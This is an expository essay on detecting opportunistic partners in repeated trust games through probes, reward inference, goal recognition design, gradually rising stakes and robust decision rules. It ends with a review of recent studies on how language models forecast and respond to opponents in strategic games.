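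Foster and Young prove that in games of this kind with slightly uncertain payoffs, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other from observed actions, however far ahead the players look and whatever learning rule they use. That player's predicted probabilities remain substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time. The result assumes perfectly rational players. A player who follows the softmax rule randomises even when one action is better, so an observer might still learn the right probabilities.

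The theorem also concerns the players' predictions about each other, so an outside observer may still find regularities in their average behaviour. In matching pennies, if each player responds to how often the other has played each side, the long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium, even though neither learns to predict the next move. Likewise, an analyst with records of many two-round trust games could forecast that about 96% of partners will cooperate in round one, without knowing which are opportunists.

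## Creating situations in which different goals lead to different actions

After twenty rounds at T = 3, the probability that the partner is an opportunist is 0.197, and more of these rounds would hardly change it. An observer with some control over the partner's circumstances can learn more from a probe, a situation in which the observer expects different types to act differently.

To choose a test, the observer predicts what each type of partner would do in every situation the observer could arrange. It then looks for a situation where the predictions differ enough to make the test worthwhile. After the partner acts, the observer updates the probability of each type with Bayes' rule and can use the result to choose the next test.

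In the example, the observer can vary the temptation. With β = 1 and a partner who does not look ahead to later temptations, the options are:

| Temptation | Opportunist defects | Committed partner defects | P(opportunist) if it cooperates | P(opportunist) if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 0.197 | Almost 1 |
| 9 | 26.9% | Almost 0% | 0.152 | Almost 1 |
| 12 | 88.1% | Almost 0% | 0.028 | Almost 1 |
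| 20 | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |
| 30 | Almost 100% | 50% | Almost 0 | 0.329 |
| 40 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 0 | 0.197 |

At T = 9 an opportunist slightly prefers to cooperate, so cooperation is only weak evidence of commitment. At T = 12 defecting is worth 2 more to an opportunist than cooperating, and seeing the partner cooperate lowers the predicted probability of defection at T = 15 from 19.6% to 2.8%. The two types' behavior differs most at T = 20, halfway between their thresholds of 10 and 30. At T = 40 both types almost always defect, so the observer would lose the partner and learn almost nothing.

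A probe can miss types that are not on the observer's list. A mildly committed partner, with an inner cost of 4, has a threshold of 14. It would cooperate at T = 12 with probability 88% and then defect at T = 15 with probability 73%. Cooperation at T = 12 is evidence that the partner's threshold is above 12, but the observer needs to know whether it is above 15.

### What a probe costs

Suppose the observer gains 2 when the partner cooperates and loses 10 when the partner defects, as in the trust game. One round at T = 15 is still to come. The probability that the partner is an opportunist is 0.197, so the observer would decline to trust the partner in that round. If the observer plays one more ordinary round at T = 3 and then declines, it earns about 2.

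If the observer replaces the ordinary round with a probe at T = 12, the partner has a 17% chance of defecting, so the observer earns −0.08 on average in that round. If the partner passes the probe, trusting it at T = 15 is worth 1.66. The two rounds together are worth 1.29. A probe at T = 9 is less informative but safer, and raises the total to 1.54, which is still less than the observer would earn without probing.

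The probe at T = 12 is worthwhile if the observer loses less than about 6 from a failure. The best probes therefore tempt the partner without exposing the observer to much loss. For instance, a buyer could insure a deposit that a supplier could still keep. A probe that risks a larger loss can also make sense if many rounds at T = 15 lie ahead, because the observer can use the result in all of them.

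### A partner who sees the larger temptation coming

These figures change if an opportunist knows that T = 15 comes next and expects the observer to trust it then. Cooperating now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5 to the opportunist, more than the 12 it would get by defecting. It therefore passes the probe with probability 92%, and passing lowers the observer's probability that it is an opportunist only from 0.197 to 0.185. The observer should still decline at T = 15, so it gains nothing from the probe.

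An earlier probe works better. If the large temptation is n rounds away, cooperating now is worth 10 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ, because the opportunist expects to collect 15 at that point instead of the usual 10:

| Rounds until T = 15 | Value of cooperating at T = 12 | Opportunist passes | P(opportunist) after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 | 92% | 0.185 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 72% | 0.150 |
| 10 | 11.7 | 44% | 0.097 |
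| 20 | 10.6 | 20% | 0.047 |
| Not expected | 10 | 12% | 0.028 |

Keeping the schedule secret has a similar effect. An opportunist who believes there is only a 10% chance that T = 15 comes next values cooperation at 10.45. If an agent then passes, the probability that it is an opportunist falls to 0.041.

The partner may also suspect that the offer is bait. If it thinks there is more than a one-in-six chance that it will never receive the 12, defecting is worth less than 10 and an opportunist will cooperate. A probe therefore has to look like an ordinary opportunity, and running many probes makes each one easier to recognise.

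### Steering people towards revealing choices

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, built a robot that looks for probes while it works. It has a list of goals that a person might have and, for each goal, a set of policies the person might follow. A "critical decision point" is a state in which people with different goals would take different next actions. The robot scores each state by how much the goals disagree:

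M(s, H) = sum over all pairs of goals i and j of D(π<sub>i</sub>(a | s, H), π<sub>j</sub>(a | s, H))

Here s is the state, H is the history of actions, and π<sub>i</sub> gives the probability of each next action a for a person with goal i, averaged over the policies for that goal. D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. States with a score above a chosen threshold count as critical decision points. If D is total variation distance, the score for the two types of partner is the difference between their chances of defecting: 0.001 at T = 3, 0.269 at T = 9 and 0.881 at T = 12.

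The robot searches a tree of its own possible moves and the person's likely replies. It rates each sequence by how far it advances the task and how revealing the person's next move would be. It then makes the first move in the best sequence, observes the reply, updates its beliefs and plans again.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. The robot favoured actions that suited many recipes, such as fetching a spoon. This left the more specific steps to the person, whose choice of ingredients then revealed the meal. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made an unnecessary move. Ghose and colleagues compared how many extra steps each method needed:

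| Method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Seeking the largest expected change in the robot's beliefs | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation, which updates on what it sees but does not steer | 11.0 |

The second method did badly because, when gathering information, it gave too little weight to whether its actions helped the person. In a demonstration, for example, a physical robot using this method fetched an onion while the person was making a smoothie.

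The other task was hide-and-seek between two wheeled robots, one autonomous and one controlled by a researcher. The autonomous seeker let the hider see it, which made the hider flee towards a critical decision point. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went next. It caught the hider in 27 time steps on average. A seeker that explored at random and updated its beliefs whenever it saw the hider took 39 steps longer, and one that only chased the hider took 24 steps longer.

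In simulation, the chasing seeker estimated the hider's strategy less accurately because it kept entering the hider's view and setting off evasive moves. The hider reacted to being seen but did not try to mislead the seeker. It followed one of six known policies, with a fixed evasive manoeuvre, and returned to its route once the seeker had gone. A hider that understood the method could take a misleading turn at the decision point. The cooking experiments did not have this problem because a cook who wants help has no reason to hide the recipe.

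### Learning a reward from several environments

Many rewards can be consistent with an agent's behaviour in a single environment, even with unlimited data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows how much an experimenter can learn about the agent's reward by choosing the environments.

They separate two kinds of ambiguity. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an agent does, so no experiment can detect it. They call this ambiguity "representational" and regard it as harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. "Experimental" ambiguity arises when rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere lead to the same behaviour in the environments tried so far. This is the kind that matters for conditional defection. They prove that an experimenter with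 complete control over the environment can reduce it as far as desired, provided the agent does not value every state equally.

In the first stage of the method, the experimenter offers the agent choices between pairs of states and keeps the winners, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best state remains. The experimenter finds the worst state the same way. In the second stage, the agent can either stay in some other state or accept a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of the best state, the other state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (the worst state) to 1 (the best). The experimenter finds this point of indifference by repeatedly halving the range of possible chances, and can do so for every state at once. With 1,000 states, fewer than 30 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01.

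Few experimenters have that much control. For those limited to a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh propose choosing at each step the environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining reward functions. They prove that the number of experiments this rule needs is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible plan.

They tested the approach in 10 × 10 mazes where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter saw the agent in only one maze, even the best of many attempts misjudged some square's reward by more than 5. Changing the walls can show how an agent trades one reward against another. In one illustration, an agent heads for square x until the walls put x at least 11 steps away and square y at most 4 steps away, when it goes to y instead.

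The same halving method could in principle find a partner's threshold. If the threshold lay between 3 and 35, five probes would narrow it to a range of 1. But the method works only if the partner continues after each probe, and the partner's first defection ends the relationship, so the observer would have to approach the threshold from below in small steps.

Amin and Singh also assume that the agent does what is best for it in each environment separately. An agent who knows its answers will affect how the experimenter treats it later may answer differently. The guarantee therefore does not cover an opportunist who expects to be tested, unless the experimenter's model of the environment includes those later consequences.

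### When two environments are too similar

Sometimes an observer can't design environments but can find agents with the same goal in different ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine when two such agents, called experts, are enough. Their experts choose with some randomness, as under the softmax rule. Earlier researchers had shown that, if the observer knows both experts' policies exactly, it can identify the reward up to a constant when

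rank[E − γP₀, E − γP₁] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and P₀ and P₁ describe how actions lead to new states in each environment. E is a matrix that assigns each state's value to every action available there. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns in the combined matrix.

The condition concerns potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time and so don't affect the agent's behaviour. Whether they cancel depends on where the agent goes next, so the undetectable changes differ between environments. An observer can detect any change that cancels in one environment but not the other. If the condition holds, the only change the observer can't detect is adding the same constant to every reward.

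But an observer who sees a limited number of actions never knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the experts earn 1 in the second state and nothing in the first. In one environment, the probability that the next state is the first one is 75%, whatever the expert does. In the other, that probability is 25%, except that one action taken in the first state raises it by a small amount, β (not the softmax noise parameter).

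The rank condition holds for any β above zero, but when β is small, the experts have so little influence over which state they reach that their goal barely affects their actions. Both experts' behaviour is then close to optimal even for the opposite reward, which penalises the second state, so an observer could infer that they want to avoid the state they actually prefer. In a new environment where actions do control the next state, an agent trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best achievable value, on a scale where earning 1 in every round is worth 10.

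Their solution is to measure how different the two environments are by the angle between the sets of loans that each one hides. A larger angle means a smaller possible error in a new environment. In a grid where wind pushed the experts north in one environment and east in the other, stronger wind increased the angle, and the recovered rewards worked better in other environments.

The partner's temptation works similarly. Twenty more rounds at T = 4 would lower the probability that the partner is an opportunist from 0.197 to 0.189, while one unexpected round at T = 12 lowers it to 0.028. The observer may learn very little from a small change in circumstances, even if the change satisfies a formal condition. Strategic behaviour is a separate problem, since an opportunist who imitates commitment in both environments would give the observer two consistent but misleading records.

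### Shortening the time a goal can stay hidden

An observer can also plan a whole sequence of situations in advance. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) describes how to change an environment so that an agent reveals its goal as early as possible. It measures how long a goal can stay hidden by "worst case distinctiveness", the largest number of actions an agent can take while still following an optimal route to at least two goals.

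Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport with one entrance and two boarding gates. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the measure is 4. A well-placed barrier forces passengers to turn immediately, which reduces the measure to 0. They require that such changes leave the shortest route to each gate as short as before, so the barrier doesn't inconvenience anyone.

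The measure is calculated by planning for two agents with different goals who start together and get a tiny discount for every step they share. The discount is too small to justify a detour, so the agents stay together for as long as their best routes allow. The point where they separate determines the value of the measure, and an ordinary planning program can find it without listing every route.

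A schedule of twenty rounds at T = 3 followed by one at T = 15 has a worst-case distinctiveness of 20, because an opportunist and a committed partner act alike in the first twenty rounds. Raising the temptation to 12 in round 5 reduces the distinctiveness to 4. An opportunist that knows the whole schedule values cooperation in that round at only 10.9, so it defects. The same temptation in round 20 would leave the distinctiveness at 20, because an opportunist would wait for the 15 in the final round.

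This calculation accounts for the partner knowing what is coming, but it assumes that only the payoffs in the schedule give the partner a reason to disguise its goal. In the airport, a passenger willing to walk two extra steps could start towards the wrong gate and double back. Keren and colleagues, in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, therefore extend the measure to agents who take less efficient routes, deliberately or through carelessness. An agent can hide its goal for longer if it will accept a less efficient route.

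The worst case may also be very unlikely. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* introduces a measure that weights each possible goal by its probability. This would suit an observer who already thinks most partners are committed and wants to know how long it will usually take to find out whether a particular partner is.

### Starting with small stakes

Economists have studied probing where the other side knows from the start that it is being assessed. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who are unsure of each other's motives, jointly set the stakes and can each betray the other. They begin with small stakes and raise them as the relationship continues. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) finds that trustworthy partners can achieve cooperation this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the best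 equilibria, the types separate quickly.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) simplifies the setting to a principal, who chooses the stakes, and an agent, who cooperates or betrays. The stakes, α, are between 0 and 1. Cooperating earns the agent α in that round, while betraying earns it αx and ends the relationship. Only the agent knows x. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with x above 10 will eventually betray. The principal wants the betrayal to happen while the stakes are low, but the agent will wait if it expects them to rise quickly.

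An agent with x = 15 is indifferent between betraying now and betraying in the next round if

15α<sub>now</sub> = α<sub>now</sub> + 0.9 × 15α<sub>next</sub>

The left side is the gain from betraying now, and the right side is the payoff from one more round of cooperation plus the discounted gain from betraying in the next. The two are equal when the stakes grow by about 3.7% a round. If the stakes grow more slowly, the agent does best to betray at once. Raising them from 0.2 to 1 at this rate takes about 44 rounds. For an agent with x = 12, the break-even growth rate is 1.9%, so types that are less tempted to betray take longer to expose.

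At stakes of 0.2, the agent with x = 15 gains 3 by betraying, as does the opportunist in the running example at T = 3. The agent with x = 15 betrays because it gets only 0.2 a round for cooperating and the stakes rise slowly. The opportunist in the running example gets 1 for cooperating, so it stays. To expose an opportunist using small temptations, the observer also has to keep the benefits of the relationship small.

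Starting small can also fail to reveal anything. Hua and Watson construct two equilibria with the same payoffs and the same mixture of agents, some more tempted to betray than others. In one, the stakes rise so slowly that every untrustworthy agent betrays in the first round. In the other, they rise fast enough that even the most tempted agent waits to betray until the stakes reach their maximum in round 30. A principal with a lot to lose from betrayal prefers the first, while one with little to lose prefers the second because it benefits from cooperation in the meantime.

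The first equilibrium is hard to maintain. After one round of cooperation, the principal knows that the agent is trustworthy and wants to raise the stakes to the maximum immediately. But an untrustworthy agent who expected this would have cooperated in the first round, so the test works only if the principal keeps the stakes low even after the agent cooperates. Hua and Watson therefore look for equilibria that the principal would never want to change partway through. In these, the stakes rise gradually to their maximum, all the untrustworthy agents eventually betray the principal, and the trustworthy ones never do.

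The idea has some experimental support. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let players divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Hua and Watson report that players used small first rounds to achieve cooperation, and that two later experiments with longer games also linked cooperation to gradually rising stakes.

This is the approach best suited to an opponent who expects to be tested, because it makes waiting unattractive instead of relying on surprise. However, it is slow and requires the observer to control how the stakes grow, which an observer facing a sudden jump from T = 3 to T = 15 cannot do.

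### Watching whether the partner checks the temptation

The envelope game of Hoffman and colleagues suggests that the observer can also watch whether the partner checks the size of the temptation before deciding. Suppose again that temptations of 3 are twenty times as common as temptations of 15, and that the partner learns which it faces only by looking. A committed partner doesn't need to look, since it would cooperate either way. For an opportunist, the relationship is worth 11.7 if it can look freely and defects only at T = 15, and 10 if it never looks and always cooperates.

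Looking is therefore evidence of opportunism if the partner doesn't know that anyone is watching. The evidence is not conclusive, because a committed partner might look out of curiosity. But if the partner knows that the observer will leave anyone who looks, an opportunist also keeps the envelope closed and cooperates, because the average temptation is well below 10.

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) finds that people cooperate without weighing the downsides partly to show others that they can be trusted. So someone who grants a favour without asking what it involves may be generous, or may know that asking would look bad.

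When everyone expects to be watched, not looking reveals little about the partner's type. But it still protects the observer, because an opportunist who has not looked will cooperate even when the temptation is 15. This protection disappears if the partner can learn the size of the temptation without being seen, or if the offer itself reveals it, as an unusually large deposit would.

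## Deciding how far to trust when the goal stays uncertain

An observer who cannot settle the partner's goal still has to decide whether to trust it in the round at T = 15. As in the trust game, suppose the observer gains 2 if the partner cooperates, loses 10 if it defects and gets nothing by declining. If d is the chance of defection, trusting is worth, on average,

2(1 − d) − 10d = 2 − 12d

This is positive only when d is below 1/6, or about 16.7%.

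The rule of succession's forecast of 4.5% is below that threshold, so the observer should trust, which gains 1.45 on average. The goal-based model's forecast of 19.6% is above it, and the observer should decline because trusting would lose 0.35 on average.

### The break-even prior

The 19.6% depends on a prior of 0.2 that the partner is an opportunist. With a prior of 0.1, the same calculation gives 9.8%, and trusting is worth 0.83, which reverses the decision even though the partner and its record are the same.

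The observer can find the prior at which its decision reverses by working backwards from the threshold of 1/6. An opportunist defects at T = 15 with probability 0.993, so the forecast probability of defection reaches 1/6 when the posterior probability that the partner is an opportunist is 0.168. The twenty rounds multiplied the odds that the partner is an opportunist by 0.982, so this posterior corresponds to a prior of 0.170. The observer should therefore trust the partner if it thinks fewer than about 17% of comparable partners are opportunists.

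This break-even prior is more useful to report than a single forecast. Readers who disagree about how common opportunists are can compare their own estimates with 17%, whereas a forecast of 19.6% doesn't show which prior it was based on. The break-even prior also shows how precisely the observer needs to know the share of opportunists. If 30 of 100 comparable partners were opportunists, the share would almost certainly be above 17%, and the observer could decline without refining the estimate. Two out of ten would be weak evidence either way, because an observer would see two or more about a quarter of the time even if the true share were 10%.

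The break-even prior changes with the stakes:

| Loss if betrayed | Trust if defection is less likely than | Break-even prior | Choice at 4.5% | Choice at 19.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.6% | 29% | Trust | Trust |
| 10 | 16.7% | 17% | Trust | Decline |
| 20 | 9.1% | 9% | Trust | Decline |
| 50 | 3.8% | 4% | Decline | Decline |

The two forecasts lead to different choices only if the loss is between about 8 and 42. Outside that range, the observer doesn't need to know which model is better.

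The loss from a defection should include the later earnings the observer would forgo. Suppose that if the observer declines, ordinary rounds at T = 3 continue and earn it 2 each. With a discount factor of 0.9, those rounds are worth 18, and a defection at T = 15 would end them. The threshold then falls from 1/6 to 1/15, and the break-even prior falls to about 7%.

The break-even prior also depends on choice noise. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises it to 28%, because the clean record is then better evidence of commitment. At a β of 0.1, no prior justifies trust, since even a committed partner would defect by mistake 18% of the time.

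### Choosing without a prior

Some decision rules use no prior, only the possible outcomes with each type that is still consistent with the record. In the table, the committed partner is certain to cooperate at T = 15 and the opportunist is certain to defect.

| Observer's choice | Payoff with a committed partner | Payoff with an opportunist | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
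| Trust | 2 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust with probability 1/6 | 0.33 | −1.67 | −1.67 | 1.67 |

Under the worst-case rule, the observer chooses the option whose worst payoff is highest, which is to decline. The choice is the same whether opportunists make up half of all partners or one in a million, so the observer turns away every partner as long as one bad type remains possible.

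Minimax regret is less severe. Regret is how much more the observer could have got had it known the partner's type. If the observer trusts with probability t, its regret is 2(1 − t) with a committed partner and 10t with an opportunist. The rule chooses the t that makes the larger of these as small as possible, which is t = 1/6, where the two are equal. An observer facing many such partners would trust one in six of them, chosen at random.

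This rule doesn't use the prior, but it still depends on the list of types. It can also lead the observer to trust at an expected loss. With a prior of 0.2, trusting one time in six loses about 0.06 on average, while declining loses nothing.

### Limiting the loss if the model is wrong

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, propose a compromise between relying on a model of the opponent and ignoring it. They suppose that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever suits it best. The player solves this modified game for an equilibrium, and its own strategy in that equilibrium is called a restricted Nash response. The player relies on the model completely at p = 1 and plays an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0. For zero-sum games, they prove that no strategy with the same worst-case loss does better than a restricted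 Nash response against the modelled opponent.

They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em, a form of poker. To model a rival program, they watched it play about five million hands and counted its actions in each kind of situation. They then compared restricted Nash responses with best responses, which assume that the model is exactly right. The figures show winnings per hand, in thousandths of a small bet:

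| Strategy | Against PsOpti4, when modelling PsOpti4 | Average over eight programs | Against A60, when modelling A60 | Average over eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 137 | −129 | 2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response | 85 | 43 | 582 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium, no model | 36 | 56 | 93 | 56 |

The best responses won heavily against the program they were built for and lost to most of the others. The restricted Nash responses won less against that program but still made money on average. Johanson and colleagues also built players that switched among several counter-strategies during a match. Against two programs that nobody had modelled, the player using restricted Nash responses did better than the near-equilibrium strategy, while the one using best responses did poorly.

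Suppose the observer's model gives the partner a 9.8% chance of defecting, and the observer assumes that if the model is wrong, the partner will act as an opportunist and defect. If p is the observer's confidence in the model, the overall chance of defection is 0.098p + (1 − p). This is below 1/6, the threshold for trusting, only if p is above 0.92. An observer who is 85% confident in the model should therefore decline to trust the partner, even though the model's 9.8% forecast is below the threshold.

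In poker, a little caution greatly reduced the worst-case loss and only slightly reduced winnings. Caution offers a worse trade-off in the trust decision, because an observer who trusts half as often halves both its worst-case loss and its expected gain.

Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* later refined the method by basing confidence in the model on how much data there is for each situation. The observer would then rely on the partner's record at T = 3, where it has twenty observations, but not at T = 15, where it has none. Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) applies a similar idea to rationality by having the player choose a probability that the opponent behaves irrationally. At T = 3 both types of partner want to cooperate, so the observer could accept up to a one-in-six chance that the partner would defect against its own interest.

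Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, limit the loss over a whole series of games. They call a strategy safe if, whatever the opponent does, it earns on average at least what an equilibrium strategy guarantees. In some zero-sum games, a player can safely depart from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent, provided it risks only what the opponent has already given away through mistakes.

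Twenty rounds have earned the observer 40, so it could lose 10 to the partner and still be 30 ahead. A budget based on past gains caps the total loss, but with a prior of 0.2 the bet still loses 0.35 on average. Cooperating at T = 3 makes sense even for an opportunist, so it doesn't show that the partner can be trusted.

*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) argues that many methods for exploiting opponents are vulnerable to deception and to errors in the model, and that a good method has to handle both. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, use punishment to deter exploitation. Their algorithm searches among strategies suited to different classes of opponent, and switches to enforcing a fair outcome if it finds evidence that the opponent is exploiting it. But the punishment comes in future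 rounds, and losing those does not deter an opportunist at T = 15.

### Changing the incentive

The observer may be able to change what the partner stands to gain from defecting, which can matter more than learning what the partner wants. Cutting T from 15 to 8 lowers the forecast probability of defection from 19.6% to 2.3%. The observer would need to see about 2,500 more rounds of cooperation at T = 3 to reach the same forecast at T = 15 by observation alone.

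| Temptation | Forecast of defection | Value of trusting | Value of trusting a known opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19.6% | −0.35 | −9.92 |
| 12 | 17.4% | −0.08 | −8.57 |
| 10 | 9.9% | 0.82 | −4.00 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 1.72 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.98 | 1.92 |

When the temptation T is below about 8.4, trusting is worthwhile even if the partner is certainly an opportunist, so the prior no longer affects the decision. A buyer could bring T below that level by paying a deposit in instalments or by having a third party hold the money until delivery. A penalty for defecting also lowers T, and a promise of more business raises the value of cooperating. If the partner earned 2 a round from cooperating instead of 1, the forecast at T = 15 would be about 0.1%. These measures work only if the partner believes they are real.

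Making the deal smaller can be better than refusing it. Suppose halving the deposit also halves the temptation, the observer's gain and its possible loss. The temptation T falls from 15 to 7.5, the forecast probability of defection is 1.5%, and trusting is worth 0.91, compared with zero for declining the full deal. Trusting at random half the time with the full deposit is different, because the partner would still face a temptation of 15 whenever it was trusted.

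This approach requires knowing the partner's threshold. An opportunist who could find a new partner after defecting would have a threshold of 5.5 and would defect at T = 8 with 92% probability. The observer should therefore leave a margin when setting the incentive. It should also keep the incentive in place after the partner has cooperated.

### Testing a goal-based model

A useful test of the two models holds out a whole range of temptations. Holding out five of the twenty rounds would barely distinguish the models, because all five would be at T = 3 and both models would predict them almost perfectly. With records of many partners, the observer could fit the models to rounds with T below 8 and compare their forecasts for rounds with T above 12. The observer should also test them on partners whose records were not used for fitting.

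Payoffs alone are a weak measure of forecasts, because every forecast of defection above 1/6 leads to the same choice. An observer who put the chance of defection at 17% and one who put it at 99% would both decline and get nothing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where defection counts as 1 and cooperation as 0. Lower scores are better. If 20 of 100 partners defected at T = 15, forecasting 17% for each would score 0.161 and forecasting 99% would score 0.784. The goal-based forecast of 19.6% would score 0.160, and the counting-based forecast of 4.5% would score 0.184.

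The test should include types that the model leaves out. Suppose 20% of partners are opportunists, 60% are committed and 20% are only mildly committed, with an inner cost of 4. Among those with a clean record, about 34% would defect at T = 15. A model with only the first two types, which counted everyone else as committed, would still forecast 19.6%. An observer can run this kind of check on simulated partners before meeting real ones.

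The number of trustworthy partners the observer turns away also matters. With a prior of 0.2, it turns away every partner with a clean record at T = 15. Over 100 such partners, it avoids about 20 defections, which would have lost it 196, but forgoes the 161 it would have gained from the 80 or so who would have cooperated. The policy comes out 35 ahead, with about four cooperative partners turned away for every defection avoided. Counting only the avoided defections would put the gain at 196.

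### Good play with poor forecasts

Recent studies of language models have measured play and forecasts separately, and the two often diverge. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two actions. The seeker wins a point when both players choose the same action, and otherwise the hider does. The opponents were programs, so the researchers knew each one's exact beliefs and action probabilities.

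Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on good moves raised its average score as seeker against one opponent from −13.5 to +2.3 over 50 rounds. A second version, trained to state its prediction before moving, also played better. But its forecasts of the opponent's action had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A player in this game only needs to know which action is more likely, so it can win even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

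A stronger model, GPT-5.4, was better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. It picked the best action in 66.7% of 54 decisions when it estimated the opponent's beliefs itself, and in 96.3% when the researchers gave it the true beliefs. True beliefs helped much more than beliefs shuffled between decisions, so the improvement came from their content and not just from having an extra number in the prompt.

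*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tested forecasts in a chess variant where each player can secretly change which piece the opponent must capture to win. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's hidden piece was. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given more than a 50% chance of being the hidden one, and was right once. Its Brier score at captures was 0.145, compared with 0.020 for treating all the opponent's remaining pieces as equally likely. In one game it gave two squares probabilities of 70% and 20%, captured a piece on a third square for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be the hidden one.

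Joshi also checked whether a better forecast was possible. The opponent was a program with known rules that moved its hidden status at nearly random times. Once the rules no longer revealed the answer, even a tracker with full access to the game's internal state could not reliably do better than assigning equal probabilities. There was little to infer, so the model's main failing was unwarranted confidence. The same check would help with conditional defection. If partners' thresholds vary for unobservable reasons, the best possible forecast may be the base rate.

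Better results after adding a forecast do not prove that the forecast caused them. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Werewolf, in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves. A separate program estimated each player's role and showed the estimates to the language models playing the game. Over 200 pairs of games, the good side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%, yet the players' actions matched the program's top suggestion only about 21% of the time. The good side also won more often when only the werewolves saw the estimates (31.3%) than when only the good side saw them (25.3%). Pressing players to follow the estimates more closely did not raise the good side's win rate.

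A more direct test is to remove the predictions at the moment of decision. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained agents to compete for food on a grid they could only partly see, with a network predicting where the opponent was heading. They then blanked out the predictions during play. On the map where food was plentiful, the agents kept their advantage, so the predictions had helped mainly by making training more stable. The agents lost their advantage against a well-informed opponent that pursued them instead of food.

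A model can also fail in the opposite way, by having useful information about its opponent and not acting on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three language models to read the models' estimates of an opponent's strategy. In repeated two-action games, the best response to those estimates would have earned more than the models' own play about 95% of the time.

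Sobotka and colleagues also told the models that the opponent was one of two types. When the prompt stated each type's strategy, classifiers recovered the right type from the larger models more than 75% of the time. When the types differed in their payoffs, as the opportunist and the committed partner do, accuracy was lower and sometimes close to chance, but the larger models chose the best response more often. They may have responded directly to the opponent's past actions without working out its type.

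*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) is the closest of these studies to conditional defection. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of opponent. One always cooperated, and another used the grim strategy, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects permanently. As with the two types of partner at T = 3, the model could not tell these two opponents apart while cooperation lasted.

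After reasoning, the model identified the grim opponent only 20.7% of the time, yet it gave the optimal action a probability of 87.9%. The second figure overstates how well the model played because each move was scored separately. When unsure, the model tended to defect, which triggered the opponent's permanent retaliation. Defecting was then the best reply, so the model scored well for responding to a breakdown it had caused.
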